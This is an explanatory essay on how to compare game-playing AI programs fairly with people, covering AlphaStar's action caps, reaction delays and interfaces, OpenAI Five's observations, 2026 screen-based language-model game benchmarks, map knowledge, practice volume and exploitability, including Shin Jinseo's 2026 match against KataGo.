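For the Battle.net games, DeepMind replaced the four limits with one. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar could perform at most 22 non-duplicate actions in a five-second window. This allows 264 actions a minute, only 12 percent fewer than the 300 allowed before, but the five-second limit fell by 56 percent, from 50 actions to 22. The new cap therefore barely changed AlphaStar's sustained speed and mainly reduced its bursts, as critics had asked. The old and new limits aren't exactly comparable, because the new one didn't count duplicates and AlphaStar had learned from human games to repeat commands.

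AlphaStar's cap doesn't convert directly into ordinary actions per minute (APM), because the game counts actions differently. According to a footnote in DeepMind's October announcement, one AlphaStar action can combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. Twenty-two AlphaStar actions in five seconds could therefore register as 66, or 792 APM. Camera moves also counted toward the cap, although the game doesn't count them. Looking around the map frequently therefore left AlphaStar fewer actions for controlling its units, as it does for a human player.

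A peak of 792 APM in combat would be well above anything Korzekwa found in professional games, but AlphaStar doesn't seem to have come close to that in practice. Korzekwa looked at some recordings of suspected AlphaStar games on Battle.net, posted by players, and found peaks of up to 380 APM, outside combat. He analysed these games less carefully than the December ones, but they suggest that DeepMind had removed most of the advantage in speed.

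Vinyals and colleagues report the effective actions per minute (EPM) that the game recorded for AlphaStar and its human opponents on Battle.net. The 99.9th percentile is the level a player exceeded only 0.1% of the time, or about 0.6 seconds in a ten-minute game.

| Race | Player | Mean EPM | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran | Humans | 174 | 671 | 873 |
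| Protoss | AlphaStar | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss | Humans | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg | Humans | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar had a slightly higher average than its opponents with every race and much lower peaks. The lower peaks are less reassuring than they look. No one can give 4,166 separate, considered orders a minute, so the human Zerg maximum almost certainly comes from held keys, and some of the other human peaks may as well. A fairer comparison would use only actions in combat, and the paper doesn't separate them. (AlphaStar's own Zerg maximum, 823, is slightly above the 792 that the cap seems to allow. The game may measure EPM over a shorter period than five seconds, and Vinyals and colleagues warn that the conversion is not simple.)

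TLO, who helped set the limits, wrote that AlphaStar's control was "excellent and precise" but no longer felt superhuman. His opinion is useful because he had played the earlier version, though he wasn't an independent judge.

None of these caps limits precision. During the 2019 dispute, some players suggested making a program's clicks less accurate the faster it clicks. A standard result on human movement, called Fitts's law, offers a way to set the penalty. It says that the time needed to move a pointer a distance *D* onto a target of width *W* is roughly

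*T* = *a* + *b* log₂(2*D*/*W*)

where *a* and *b* are constants measured for a given person and device. Suppose that *b* is 0.1 seconds and a soldier is 40 pixels wide on the screen. Moving the pointer to a soldier 800 pixels away then takes 0.3 seconds longer than moving it to one 100 pixels away. An action cap charges the same for both. A program that had to pay the extra time could still make good decisions quickly, but it would lose much of its advantage in picking single Stalkers out of a crowd.

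### Would a faster AlphaStar have played better?

Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar under different caps and rated each one. The last column below gives each version's predicted win rate against the one with the normal cap, calculated from the ratings with the Elo formula.

| Cap, relative to the normal one | Actions per 5 seconds | Elo | Predicted win rate against the normal version |
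|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 9% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 33% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 49% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 32% |
| No cap | No limit | 1,392 | 30% |

For example, the normal version is 395 points ahead of the one with a tenth of its speed, so it should win 91 percent of their games. It is 148 points ahead of the version with no cap, so it should win 70 percent of those games. The formula in the paper's methods section has *e* in place of 10, which would give 73 and 59 percent. The formula with 10 better fits the imitation-only AlphaStar's 87 percent win rate against the built-in AI, since the formula with *e* would give 70 percent.

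The low end of the table is easy to understand, since a player who can give only two orders every five seconds can't run a base and fight a battle. More surprisingly, halving the cap lowered AlphaStar's score by only four points, and removing it made AlphaStar worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent with more actions may refine its control of units at the expense of learning a variety of strategies.

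This explanation is plausible, but it was not tested separately. The experiment was also much smaller than AlphaStar's full training. It used one map and one match-up, stopped after 10 billion steps, and left out the exploiters. With longer training, a faster agent might learn the strategies too and overtake the others.

The results also don't rule out that speed helped against MaNa. Each version trained under its own cap and then played a fixed set of other programs, so the ratings don't measure how people would cope with a faster opponent. MaNa had never practised against Stalkers that could retreat one by one on three fronts, whereas a program trained against such control may have learned to avoid those fights.

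If the ratings at 50 and 100 percent are also nearly equal for the full AlphaStar, DeepMind could have cut the cap to 11 actions per five seconds, or 132 a minute, without losing much strength. Even if each action counts as three, that is at most 396 APM, which is within the range Korzekwa found for professionals in combat. A win under that cap would have been much harder to attribute to speed.

### Reaction delays

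A cap on a program's actions doesn't limit how quickly it responds. A program limited to one action every five seconds could still act within a few milliseconds of detecting a threat. People need roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, and longer when they have to choose between responses.

AlphaStar had two sources of delay in the Battle.net games. It took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and carry out an action. It also chose how long to wait before looking at the game again. This wait averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds, and AlphaStar could not respond to anything unexpected until it looked again.

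The delay after an event therefore varied. If AlphaStar had looked exactly every 370 milliseconds, an event would have waited between 0 and 370 milliseconds for the next look, or 185 on average. Adding the processing time gives a total of 110 to 480 milliseconds, with an average of 295. Uneven waits make the average longer, because an event is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If *X* is the length of the gap, the average wait is

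E[*X*²] / (2E[*X*])

If half the gaps last 100 milliseconds and half last 640, the average gap is still 370 milliseconds, but the average wait rises to about 284 milliseconds and the total delay to about 394.

DeepMind gave an average reaction time of 350 milliseconds for the December 2018 version of AlphaStar. This was the sum of about 250 milliseconds between observations, 50 for the network to choose an action and 50 for communication with the game. The same sum for the 2019 version is 480 milliseconds, so AlphaStar had become slower to react by this measure. Both sums overstate the delay after a typical event, because they count the whole gap between observations and a typical event happens partway through it.

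OpenAI limited the speed of its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, more directly. It raised the program's reaction time from about 80 milliseconds to 200 before the matches against professionals in August 2018.

The SkillCraft figure of 720 milliseconds is the time players take to act after moving the view, so it isn't directly comparable to a program's reaction delay. Thompson and colleagues call it an analogue of reaction time because the players themselves decide when to move the view. A player may already know what to do on arriving, which shortens the delay, or may need a moment to switch from fighting to managing the economy, which lengthens it. A program with a delay of 350 milliseconds therefore isn't necessarily reacting twice as fast as the average amateur.

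Average reaction time also doesn't show the fastest reactions, just as average APM doesn't show bursts. AlphaStar chose when to make each observation, so it could in principle observe every step of the game during a battle and observe less often at other times. It would then have responded to some events in 110 to 155 milliseconds, faster than any person, while its average stayed well above 300 milliseconds.

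A minimum delay on every action would prevent this and stop some of the tricks that make fast control so powerful. With a long enough delay, for example, the Zerglings in the siege-tank demonstration could not move away before the shell arrived, no matter how many orders the script could give. Some commentators proposed a delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds as the only limit on AlphaStar, with no action cap. AlphaStar would then have to predict what its opponent was about to do, but it could still give planned orders to several groups of soldiers much faster than a person could. For a match against professionals, a minimum delay of about 200 milliseconds and a cap on actions over short periods, based on human combat speeds, would address both problems, and spectators could check both limits from the recorded games.

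## What changes when a program reads game data instead of a screen?

Action caps and delays limit how fast a program responds, but not how much information it gets at once. The version of AlphaStar that beat MaNa read exact data on every visible unit on the map in each observation. MaNa could have found any of that information, but only one screenful at a time.

### Four ways to see the game

Researchers have given StarCraft II programs four main kinds of access to the game.

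A program that works from pixels gets roughly the picture a person sees and has to recognise the units in it. The 2017 release of SC2LE did not offer a pixel interface. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes it as one of three interfaces, along with feature layers and the raw interface.

PySC2 presents the game as feature layers, which are stacked grids that each record one kind of fact, such as unit type, owner or remaining health. One set of grids, the minimap, covers the whole map coarsely, and another, the screen, covers the current view in detail. Unit types and health appear only on the screen grids. A program can therefore read that a unit is a Stalker without recognising it from an image, but it must first move its view to the unit. Vinyals and colleagues tried playing from these layers and found that grids of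 64 by 64 squares were enough for a person to select and control single Zerglings.

The raw interface lists every visible unit with its exact values and lets a program select any group of units anywhere on the map. DeepMind (2019) meant this kind of data when it said AlphaStar learned directly from "raw game data", though readers could easily take the phrase to mean pixels.

The camera interface starts from the same list, but hides some details of enemy units outside a movable view and allows some commands only inside that view. The Battle.net version of AlphaStar used this interface. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) uses "raw interface" for a version that includes such a view, which it calls a virtual camera, so a program described as using the raw interface may or may not have had a camera limit.

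### A damaged unit just off the screen

Suppose a fight breaks out just beyond the edge of the player's screen. The player's soldiers can see the enemy units, so the fog of war doesn't hide them. An enemy Immortal drops to a tenth of its health, and the player should finish it off now.

A human player sees coloured dots on the minimap, and perhaps an alert that their soldiers are taking damage. The dots don't show which enemy is the Immortal or how badly it is hurt. The player has to move the view to the fight, compare the health bars and click on the right unit in a moving crowd. The amateurs in the SkillCraft study took their first action about 0.7 seconds, on average, after moving the view somewhere new.

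| Access | Before the view moves | After the view moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | Dots on the minimap | A short health bar, once the player finds it |
| Pixels | The same dots, if the program reads them correctly | The same health bar, once the program has processed a new image |
| Feature layers | Enemy units in a coarse grid, without type or health | Type and health as numbers in a finer grid |
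| Camera interface | An entry for the Immortal, with some details hidden | The full entry, with exact health |
| Raw interface | The full entry, with exact health | No view to move |

The camera row assumes that health is among the hidden details. AlphaStar would have to use one of its limited actions to move the camera to get the Immortal's exact health at the next observation. With the raw interface, the next observation includes the health of every visible unit, including the Immortal, without a camera move.

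The comparison changes if the damaged unit is the player's own. Descriptions of AlphaStar's camera mention hidden details only for enemy units, so it apparently received the exact health of its own units wherever they were. It could also select them anywhere and send them to places outside the camera view. In principle, it could pull a badly damaged Stalker out of a fight outside that view, which a person could do only by luck.

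### Why a camera makes attention scarce

A player with one view can watch a fight or manage a base, but not both. Suppose that the player has *n* places to watch and visits them in turn for *t* seconds each. Something that happens at a random moment in one of these places is in view with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise, it goes unseen for (*n* − 1)*t*/2 seconds on average, until the player comes back. The average delay before the player sees it is therefore

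(*n* − 1)²*t* / (2*n*)

Professional players keep the camera in one place for about 2.5 seconds. A player who checked each place in turn at that pace would see an event after an average delay of 1.7 seconds with three places to watch and 4 seconds with five. Real players do better by using the minimap and its alerts to decide where to look next. But their delay still grows with the number of places, while a program using the raw interface sees events in five places as quickly as in one.

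Attacking in several places at once therefore works well against people but much less well against a program that sees everything. Vinyals and colleagues wrote of earlier bots that superhuman abilities, such as viewing the whole map at once, make certain strategies useless. David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar's interface at DeepMind, used chess in a 2020 thesis to illustrate how much the conditions of play matter. Choi wrote that chess with no time limit depends much more on brute-force search, while a limit of a microsecond makes it a test of efficient code, with almost no room for planning.

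Top players work hard to get round the limit. 飯田 (2026), in *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に*, describes a video of the professional player Faker at the 2026 world championship of League of Legends, a team game in which each player controls one character. While walking across the map, Faker checked other parts of it and the players' items more than 20 times in seven seconds. He reportedly notices what has changed since his last look rather than taking in everything he sees. He may also do some of the switching to keep his fingers warm.

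### What the camera cost AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues tested how the camera interface affected versions of AlphaStar trained only to imitate human games. Playing Protoss against the built-in AI's Elite level, these versions won 96 percent of their games without the camera interface and 87 percent with it.

Adding the camera raised the share of games lost from 4 to 13 percent. Under the Elo formula, the two versions' win rates correspond to leads of about 552 and 330 points over the built-in AI. With that 222-point difference, the version without a camera would be expected to win 78 percent of games against the version with one. This is only a rough estimate, because the two versions played the same opponent and not each other.

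The paper reports the same two percentages for a different experiment. After training on a large set of human games, AlphaStar trained further on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. This raised its win rate against the same built-in AI from 87 to 96 percent in games between two Protoss players. Against this opponent, then, seeing the whole map in detail helped about as much as extra training on very strong players' games.

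The result may not carry over to matches against professionals. The built-in AI, unlike MaNa, probably doesn't take advantage of an opponent who is looking the wrong way. The agents had also not been through league training, which might have closed the gap by teaching them to use the camera better, or widened it by teaching the versions without a camera to exploit their full view. In DeepMind's internal ratings for the January 2019 version, the camera appeared to make little difference after a week of training, though that version then lost to MaNa.

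A program that uses a camera has to learn where to look as well as what to do. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a later StarCraft II program whose developers removed the camera limit to make learning easier. In this respect, the program's results are comparable with those of the AlphaStar version that won in December 2018, but not with those of the Battle.net version.

### The advantages that remained

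Even with the camera, AlphaStar's controls gave it two advantages over people, according to Vinyals and colleagues. It could select any set of units anywhere on the map, while people rely on control groups, which are sets of units assigned to a key in advance. It could also target places outside its view more accurately than a person can.

AlphaStar's targeting was limited to a grid of 256 by 256 points covering the map, whether or not the target was in view. People click precisely on the main screen but much less precisely on the minimap, so AlphaStar was less accurate than people inside its view and more accurate outside it.

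Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar did not seem to use these extra abilities in practice, and they suggest this is because it had learned from people, who don't have them. This is plausible, given the penalty for drifting away from human play. But the penalty only discouraged such drift, so an unusual selection that won enough games could still have survived.

They cite a statement by TLO, printed with the paper, in support. TLO wrote that AlphaStar was better than people in some ways and worse in others, and that playing it felt very fair. About the camera, he wrote that "when I multi-task it doesn't always catch everything at the same time". This is evidence that AlphaStar's attention had become limited enough for a professional to notice. But TLO, who had helped set the limits, doesn't mention that AlphaStar could select units anywhere or target outside its view. The recordings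 of AlphaStar's Battle.net games are public, so researchers could check how often it selected scattered units that weren't in a control group, or gave precise orders outside its view.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* calls the interface as fair as possible and argues that the information it gives a program isn't significantly different from what the standard interface provides. This is true of what a player could find out, but it ignores the effort of finding it. A human player has to read health bars by eye and can misjudge them in a crowded fight, while AlphaStar received exact numbers for everything in view.

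### OpenAI Five saw everything at once

OpenAI Five had no camera limit. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program received about 16,000 values at each step instead of an image. These values covered up to 189 units and included the position, health, attack damage and movement speed of each. For heroes, they also included items, abilities and whether the hero was invisible.

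OpenAI Five received every unit's hit points at each of the last 16 steps. It observed every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames a second, so this record covered about two seconds. The program could compare how fast every visible unit was losing health, while a person would have to watch each health bar. Handwritten rules also estimated some things the game doesn't show directly, such as whether a given unit was attacking the program's hero.

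Berner and colleagues took care to give OpenAI Five only information that people can get. They acknowledge that it received all of this information at every step, while a person has to click around the map and open menus to find it. OpenAI Five would have received 52 complete updates in the seven seconds Faker took to make about 20 partial checks. However, its data left out a few small things that people can see.

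They chose this design because they wanted to study strategy and decision-making instead of vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power they needed. They also say they do not believe the differences significantly bias a comparison with people.

That belief is more reasonable for Dota 2 than it would be for StarCraft. Each Dota player controls one hero and has four teammates to watch other parts of the map, so players have less need to divide their attention. But 52 complete updates against 20 glances is a large difference, and Berner and colleagues don't report how much weaker OpenAI Five would have been with a camera. Its win over the world champions shows that it could play better than they did when given complete, exact information, but not that it could have gathered the information as they did.

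### Playing from the screen in 2026

General-purpose AI models can now interpret images and operate a mouse and keyboard, so researchers can test them on games without a special interface. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) does this with League of Legends. The benchmark has 36 tasks, each with a different character and a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes. One task is to reach level 6, learn a particular ability and gain a set amount of health. The model receives screenshots and sends clicks and key presses, and the game keeps running while the model decides what to do. A separate program reads the game's data to check whether the model has succeeded, but the model never sees that data.

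Yu tested three models at three levels of reasoning effort. The best, GPT-6 Astra, completed 9 of the 36 tasks at both low and medium effort. The models succeeded in 40 of their 324 total attempts, and 38 of those successes were in tasks about gathering resources or developing the character. No model killed an enemy player's character or helped a teammate kill one, although the opponents were bots at beginner difficulty.

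Two people who had each played more than 200 League of Legends matches tried the same tasks as the models under the same time limits, and they completed all 36. Yu presents this as proof that the tasks are possible, not as an estimate of how well people in general would do. Two hundred matches is modest experience for this game, but the models still did far worse.

Failures had several causes. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash answered in about 3 seconds at low effort, less than half the time GPT-6 Astra took, but completed only 2 tasks. In one recorded attempt, it kept clicking in the wrong places and spent many of its turns stuck in the shop menu. In a task that required killing a monster and then destroying a tower, GPT-6 Astra took 145 seconds to respond to one screenshot. During that time its character killed the monster and then died, and the model's click landed on a warning about inactivity.

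*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple shooting game in which up to four characters collect coins or fight one another. In the main tests, models received both the screen image and a text file of game data, so those scores don't measure play from the screen alone. In the single-player level, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.93 out of 1 when the game waited for each answer, but 0.22 when the game advanced every 250 milliseconds without waiting. A handwritten bot scored 0.37 in both conditions. The baselines were this bot and a program that acts at random, so the scores don't show how the models compare with people.

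Another test varied the input Gemini received. The table shows Gemini's average score across the single-player level and a level for four cooperating players.

| Input | Game waits | Game keeps running | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game data as text | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1.5 seconds |
| Screen image | 0.69 | 0.15 | 2.9 seconds |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.18 | 3.0 seconds |

The image was much more useful to Gemini than the data. Gemini hit with 79 percent of its shots using the image alone and 11 percent using the data alone. One likely reason is that the data was incomplete. The published example gives the positions of coins and of turrets, the guns that fire at players, but not of the obstacles around them. Aiming is probably also easier from an image, which shows how far the target is from the crosshair, than from a list of coordinates. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could make good use of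 exact data because they had trained on it for the equivalent of many years of play, whereas Gemini had no training on this game.

### Is reading the screen a test of strategy?

A common objection to these benchmarks is that they test vision and not strategy. LOLPlay gives this some support, because a model that can't click the right button in the shop can't carry out a plan for what to buy, and its score is then nearly useless as a measure of planning. In ROAR, adding game data to the image raised Gemini's score from 0.69 to 0.86 when the game waited for the model, so relying on the image alone had lowered its score.

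But in real time, slow responses held these models back far more than poor vision did. With the game running, the extra data raised Gemini's score by 0.03, while stopping the game raised it by 0.68. These effects may differ in size for newer models, since those in LOLPlay are a generation later than those in ROAR.

The objection also doesn't justify giving a program the whole map, because deciding where to look is part of strategy in an RTS game. The raw interface removes that decision along with the work of recognising units. With feature layers or the camera interface, a program gets unit types and health as numbers but still has to choose which part of the map to see in detail. For a test of planning against people, this is a better compromise than either pixels or the raw interface.

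Playing from the screen is the right test of whether a program can play on an ordinary computer as a person does, which is closer to what Yu set out to measure. Yu could find out how much of the models' failure is due to vision by giving them the game data that the scoring program already reads and rerunning the same 36 tasks.

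## What may a program know before the game starts?

Restricting a program to a camera view limits what it can find out during a game, but not what it learned beforehand. A player may already know the map, which strategies tend to work, and the opponent's habits when the game starts. Human professionals study all of these, so preparation isn't unfair in itself. But a program can practise for far longer than any person, and the way a match is organised can keep the person from learning anything about the program.

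### Knowing the map

In StarCraft II, fog hides enemy units but not the ground. A player who has practised on a map still has a large advantage over one seeing it for the first time. The practised player knows where the opponent can start, which mineral deposits are safest to expand to, and which narrow passages, called choke points, a few buildings can close.

Walking distance affects the opening too. Suppose enemy soldiers need 40 seconds to cross one map and 55 to cross a larger one. On the larger map, a player can have the first defenders ready 15 seconds later. A Brood War worker takes 12.5 seconds to train, so a player who knows the distance can safely train one more worker before the defenders.

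Professionals know all this as well, because Blizzard publishes the pool of maps for ranked games and players practise on them. The pool had seven maps when AlphaStar played on Battle.net, and Blizzard had changed it a few weeks earlier. Instead of retraining AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues had it play only on the four maps that had stayed in the pool: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. The normal rules allowed this, since human players also have to accept only four of the seven. But AlphaStar's rating doesn't show how well it would have played on the three new maps.

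A program will probably play worse on a new map. The agents that played in December 2018 had trained for one map, Catalyst, where the walking distance between the starting bases never changes, so they couldn't learn there how the timing of an attack should depend on distance. A program that has memorized a good spot for a building also wins as often as one that chooses the spot by the features that make it good, until the map changes. Training on several maps helps, but seven maps provide only seven examples of how an entrance or a route can look.

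To measure the loss, researchers could train one version of a program with a certain map and another version without it, then test both on that map against the same opponents:

loss = (win rate with practice on the map) − (win rate without it)

Comparing one program's results on old and new maps would be less reliable, because some maps favour one race over another. The experiment would be fairly easy to run with programs as opponents. Vinyals and colleagues used 11,000 full games to estimate each rating in their ablations, which is enough to measure a win rate to within about one percentage point. Arranging enough games against people would be much harder. AlphaStar won 68 percent of its 90 rated games, but researchers would need about 360 games with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 68 to 58 percent.

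The AlphaStar ablations of the action cap, the camera and the opponent's observations, described earlier, all used a single map, Kairos Junction, with the program playing Protoss. The effects could be larger or smaller on other maps. For example, an army can attack from several sides more easily on a map with more open ground, so extra actions might be worth more there. The Brood War contests cover more maps. In the 2015 AIIDE contest, every bot played every other bot on each of ten maps.

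### Strategies learned from people

AlphaStar first learned to play StarCraft II by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. These games came from slightly earlier versions of StarCraft II than the one it later played on Battle.net, and they also influenced the rest of its training.

Vinyals and colleagues extracted a summary, called *z*, of the player's strategy in each recorded game. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point in the game. During league training, the main agents often received a *z* from a randomly chosen human game and earned extra reward for following it.

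The reward for the opening depends on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. Suppose the human built a Gateway, a Cybernetics Core and then a second main building, while the program built the last two in the opposite order. Two items are in the wrong place, so the distance is 2. For the rest of the game, the reward depends on how many entries differ between two yes-or-no lists of what each player made.

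These rewards keep a program from abandoning aircraft just because its first games with them go badly. If *z* comes from a game in which a person used aircraft, the program earns a reward for building them even when it loses, so it can keep practising until it starts to win with them. On Battle.net, AlphaStar played without a *z* and chose its own strategies.

An ablation shows how much each use of human data added. The last column gives each version's win rate against the version in the row above, as predicted by the Elo formula.

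| Use of human data | Elo | Predicted win rate against the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | – |
| Imitation only, with no further training | 936 | 99% |
| Imitation, then training against other agents | 1,020 | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 | 90% |
| The same, with rewards for following *z* | 1,540 | 69% |

The version without human data was very weak. On the same scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, and the built-in AI's Very Easy level is rated 418. The version that started from imitation and then trained freely gained only 84 points over pure imitation. Adding a penalty for drifting from human play gained another 380. So human games were a useful starting point, but most of the later improvement came only when the program also had to stay close to human play.

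This experiment shows that DeepMind's method depended heavily on human knowledge at this scale of training. As in the action-cap ablation, training ran for about a twentieth of the steps that a full AlphaStar agent processed. A program that starts from nothing might need much longer before it learns anything useful, so the result doesn't show that a program needs human games to play StarCraft well.

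Human players copy openings from one another, and few professionals invented most of the strategies they use, so learning from human games doesn't make AlphaStar's wins unfair. It does weaken any claim that the program worked out StarCraft strategy for itself.

### How much practice did AlphaStar have?

Vinyals and colleagues give enough detail for a rough estimate. Each agent trained for 44 days, or 3.8 million seconds, and the system processed about 50,000 of its steps every second. That is 190 billion steps. The system used each piece of data twice, which leaves about 95 billion different steps. In its test games, AlphaStar waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations. If it did the same in training, then

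95 billion × 0.37 seconds ≈ 35 billion seconds ≈ 1,100 years

At ten minutes a game, this is almost 60 million games for each agent. The total would be twice as high if the figure of 50,000 steps a second counted only new data. Each agent had 16,000 games running at once, which at normal speed would amount to about 1,900 years of play in 44 days, so the estimate is roughly the right size.

A professional who played ten hours a day, every day, for ten years would accumulate 36,500 hours of play, or a little over four years non-stop. An AlphaStar agent had about 270 times as much, not counting the recorded human games, which would take about 18 years to watch at normal speed.

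A win shows who played better on the day, however long each side practised. Judging how quickly a program learns requires comparing practice too, and professionals need far less of it. People also get more from each game, since they can read guides, ask a coach what went wrong and test one idea at a time.

### An opponent who remembers

A program that stays the same from game to game is easier to beat on the tenth attempt than on the first, however much it has practised, because the opponent can learn what it does, find a weakness and keep using it. Exploitability measures how badly a fixed strategy loses to the best counter to it.

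Suppose that a program wins 70 percent of its games against people who have never met it. One of them needs four games to find a plan that cuts the program's win rate to 30 percent. The program's expected results then depend on the length of the match:

| Format | Expected wins for the program |
|---|---|
| Single games against strangers | 70% |
| Five games against this person | 62% |
| Twenty games against this person | 38% |

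The program is the favourite over five games and the underdog over twenty, although its play never changes.

AlphaStar played its Battle.net games under the conditions that best suit a fixed program. It used anonymous accounts, and the final version played under several of them, partly to avoid identification. DeepMind halted an earlier test, of the version from halfway through training, after 50 games because it was no longer anonymous, although its rating was still rising. AlphaStar wasn't told who its opponents were either, so it couldn't prepare for them. Vinyals and colleagues write that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play."

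AlphaStar's developers tested its exploitability against other programs. The main exploiters in its league became less successful as training went on. The main agents also did steadily better against a separate set of 17 programs, each trained to follow a particular strategy, such as a Cannon Rush or early aircraft. Both results suggest that the main agents became harder to exploit. However, the exploiters searched for weaknesses by playing huge numbers of games, starting from an imitation of human play, whereas a person may notice a weakness after one strange decision and then build a plan around it.

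Such weaknesses don't always show in ratings. In another ablation, one version of AlphaStar trained only by self-play, while another split its games between self-play and past versions. Their ratings were nearly the same, at 1,519 and 1,540. But when Vinyals and colleagues tested each against the past version it found hardest to beat, the first won 46 percent of games on average and the second won 71 percent. An opponent who could choose its strategy would therefore have a much better chance against the first.

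The five-game matches of December 2018 gave TLO and MaNa more chances to learn than single games would have, but both faced a new agent in every game. TLO had reportedly assumed he was playing the same one throughout. Mixing strategies is a sound way to avoid exploitation, and human players do it too, but their habits of control and judgement stay the same, and an opponent can learn those over a series. MaNa won only in the eleventh game, by finding a trick and repeating it within that game.

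### Bots that learn between games

Brood War bots, unlike AlphaStar, can adapt to their opponents over a contest by saving files between rounds. To keep this fair, the organisers let a bot read what it saved during a round only after every bot has finished that round, so none gains an advantage from when its games take place (AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition, 2015).

A bot called Aiur improved the most that year, raising its win rate from 63 percent at round 20 to 73 percent at round 90. Each of the 22 bots played 21 games a round, so this gain took almost 1,500 games, or about 70 against each opponent.

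People learn much faster than bots. After the contest, Djem5, one of the best Protoss players outside Korea, played three of the top four bots and won all seven games. The contest's winner, tscmoo, lost its first game after putting defences at its second base and leaving its main base open. It used much the same plan in the next game and lost again. It repeated the plan partly because the organiser had forgotten to copy the data from the first game, so tscmoo had no record that the plan had failed.

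ZZZKBot had finished second, winning 88 percent of its games, by attacking with Zerglings as early as possible every time. Djem5 saw the attack coming, stopped it with armed towers, and did the same in the next game. The organiser concluded that people need only one or two games to find and exploit these bots' small mistakes. Some of the bots could beat decent amateurs in single games but did badly in a series.

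The organiser also thought the short matches were a little unfair to the bots. A bot built for thousands of games can lose a few while it tries risky openings and still do well overall, but a three-game match ends before it can benefit from what it learns. Even a 20-game series, like those ROA-Star played against professionals, would be too short for a bot that learns as slowly as Aiur.

### What happened when people adapted to Go programs

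Go has no fog of war and doesn't require players to act within milliseconds, so it shows more clearly what people can do once they know a program well. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any person. He lost the first and won the other two.

The match terms favored Shin. PC Gamer's September headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits this. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he also had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

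In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about Shin's match against KataGo. KataGo began the first game with a very unusual third move. Shin took this as a sign that it was trying to exploit him instead of playing the best moves, so he played too defensively, then too aggressively, and lost. In the second game, he played a long corner sequence called the flying knife, which fills a lot of the board and leaves less room for complications. Morse thinks KataGo evaluated the resulting fight as too difficult for its opponent. But Shin had already memorised KataGo's own answers, a possibility the program cannot account for.

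Shin won that game by four and a half points and the third by eleven and a half. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits the last win to a plan to avoid fights and secure territory. Shin gave up about seven points of his starting advantage during the game, and Morse believes he did so partly on purpose, to keep the position simple. Edaily's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) reports that Shin said he had played his own Go rather than imitating AI.

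It is hard to say how much of the comeback was due to adaptation. Morse estimates that professionals win about 10 percent of casual games against FineArt, another top program, with the same handicap and one minute a move. A player with a 10 percent chance in each game would win at least two out of three only 3 percent of the time, so Shin probably had better odds than that. But he was also a stronger player with more time to think, and KataGo was not using its special settings for handicap games. The time limits may have mattered a lot. In *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Se-dol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, told Kim that he had lost to AI even with two stones, and barely won when it had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time.

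Researchers found a more serious weakness in KataGo by training another program to beat it. KataGo misjudged whether groups of stones would survive when one group surrounded another. People could easily understand and exploit this mistake, even though KataGo was much better than them at nearly everything else. KataGo's developers then trained it on such positions, and Morse says the trick no longer works. This weakness played no part in Shin's wins.

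A weakness of this kind can therefore exist in one version of a program and be gone from the next. Morse suspects that KataGo has others, but finds looking for them boring because he thinks it isn't really about Go. That argument is less persuasive for StarCraft, where professionals play series of several games and study an opponent's recorded games beforehand, and where it is normal to win by finding an opponent's bad habit and exploiting it until they stop.

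## What do language models' results in these games show?

AlphaStar needed an action cap because it could act faster than a person, but the language models that researchers now test on these games are too slow. A model can need several seconds, sometimes much longer, to process a description of the game and choose an action, and in an ordinary match the opponent keeps playing meanwhile.

Most benchmarks either give the model extra time or use ordinary code for part of the work, and either change leaves some of the game's skills untested. In a few others, the model writes a bot in advance and makes no decisions during the game.

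### What happens while the model thinks

At the speed people normally play, StarCraft II advances 22.4 steps a second. If a model takes 10 seconds to answer, 224 steps go by before each answer, and the model makes 60 decisions in a ten-minute game.

Its reactions take longer than 10 seconds on average because, as with AlphaStar, the program doesn't detect an event until it next observes the game. If each answer takes *L* seconds, the wait for the next observation averages *L*/2, and the answer then takes another *L*. The average delay is therefore 1.5*L*, and the longest is 2*L*.

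| Time per decision | Game steps per decision | Decisions in ten minutes | Average delay after an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 seconds (AlphaStar) | 8 | 1,600 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 67 | 200 | 4.5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 224 | 60 | 15 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 1,344 | 10 | 90 seconds |

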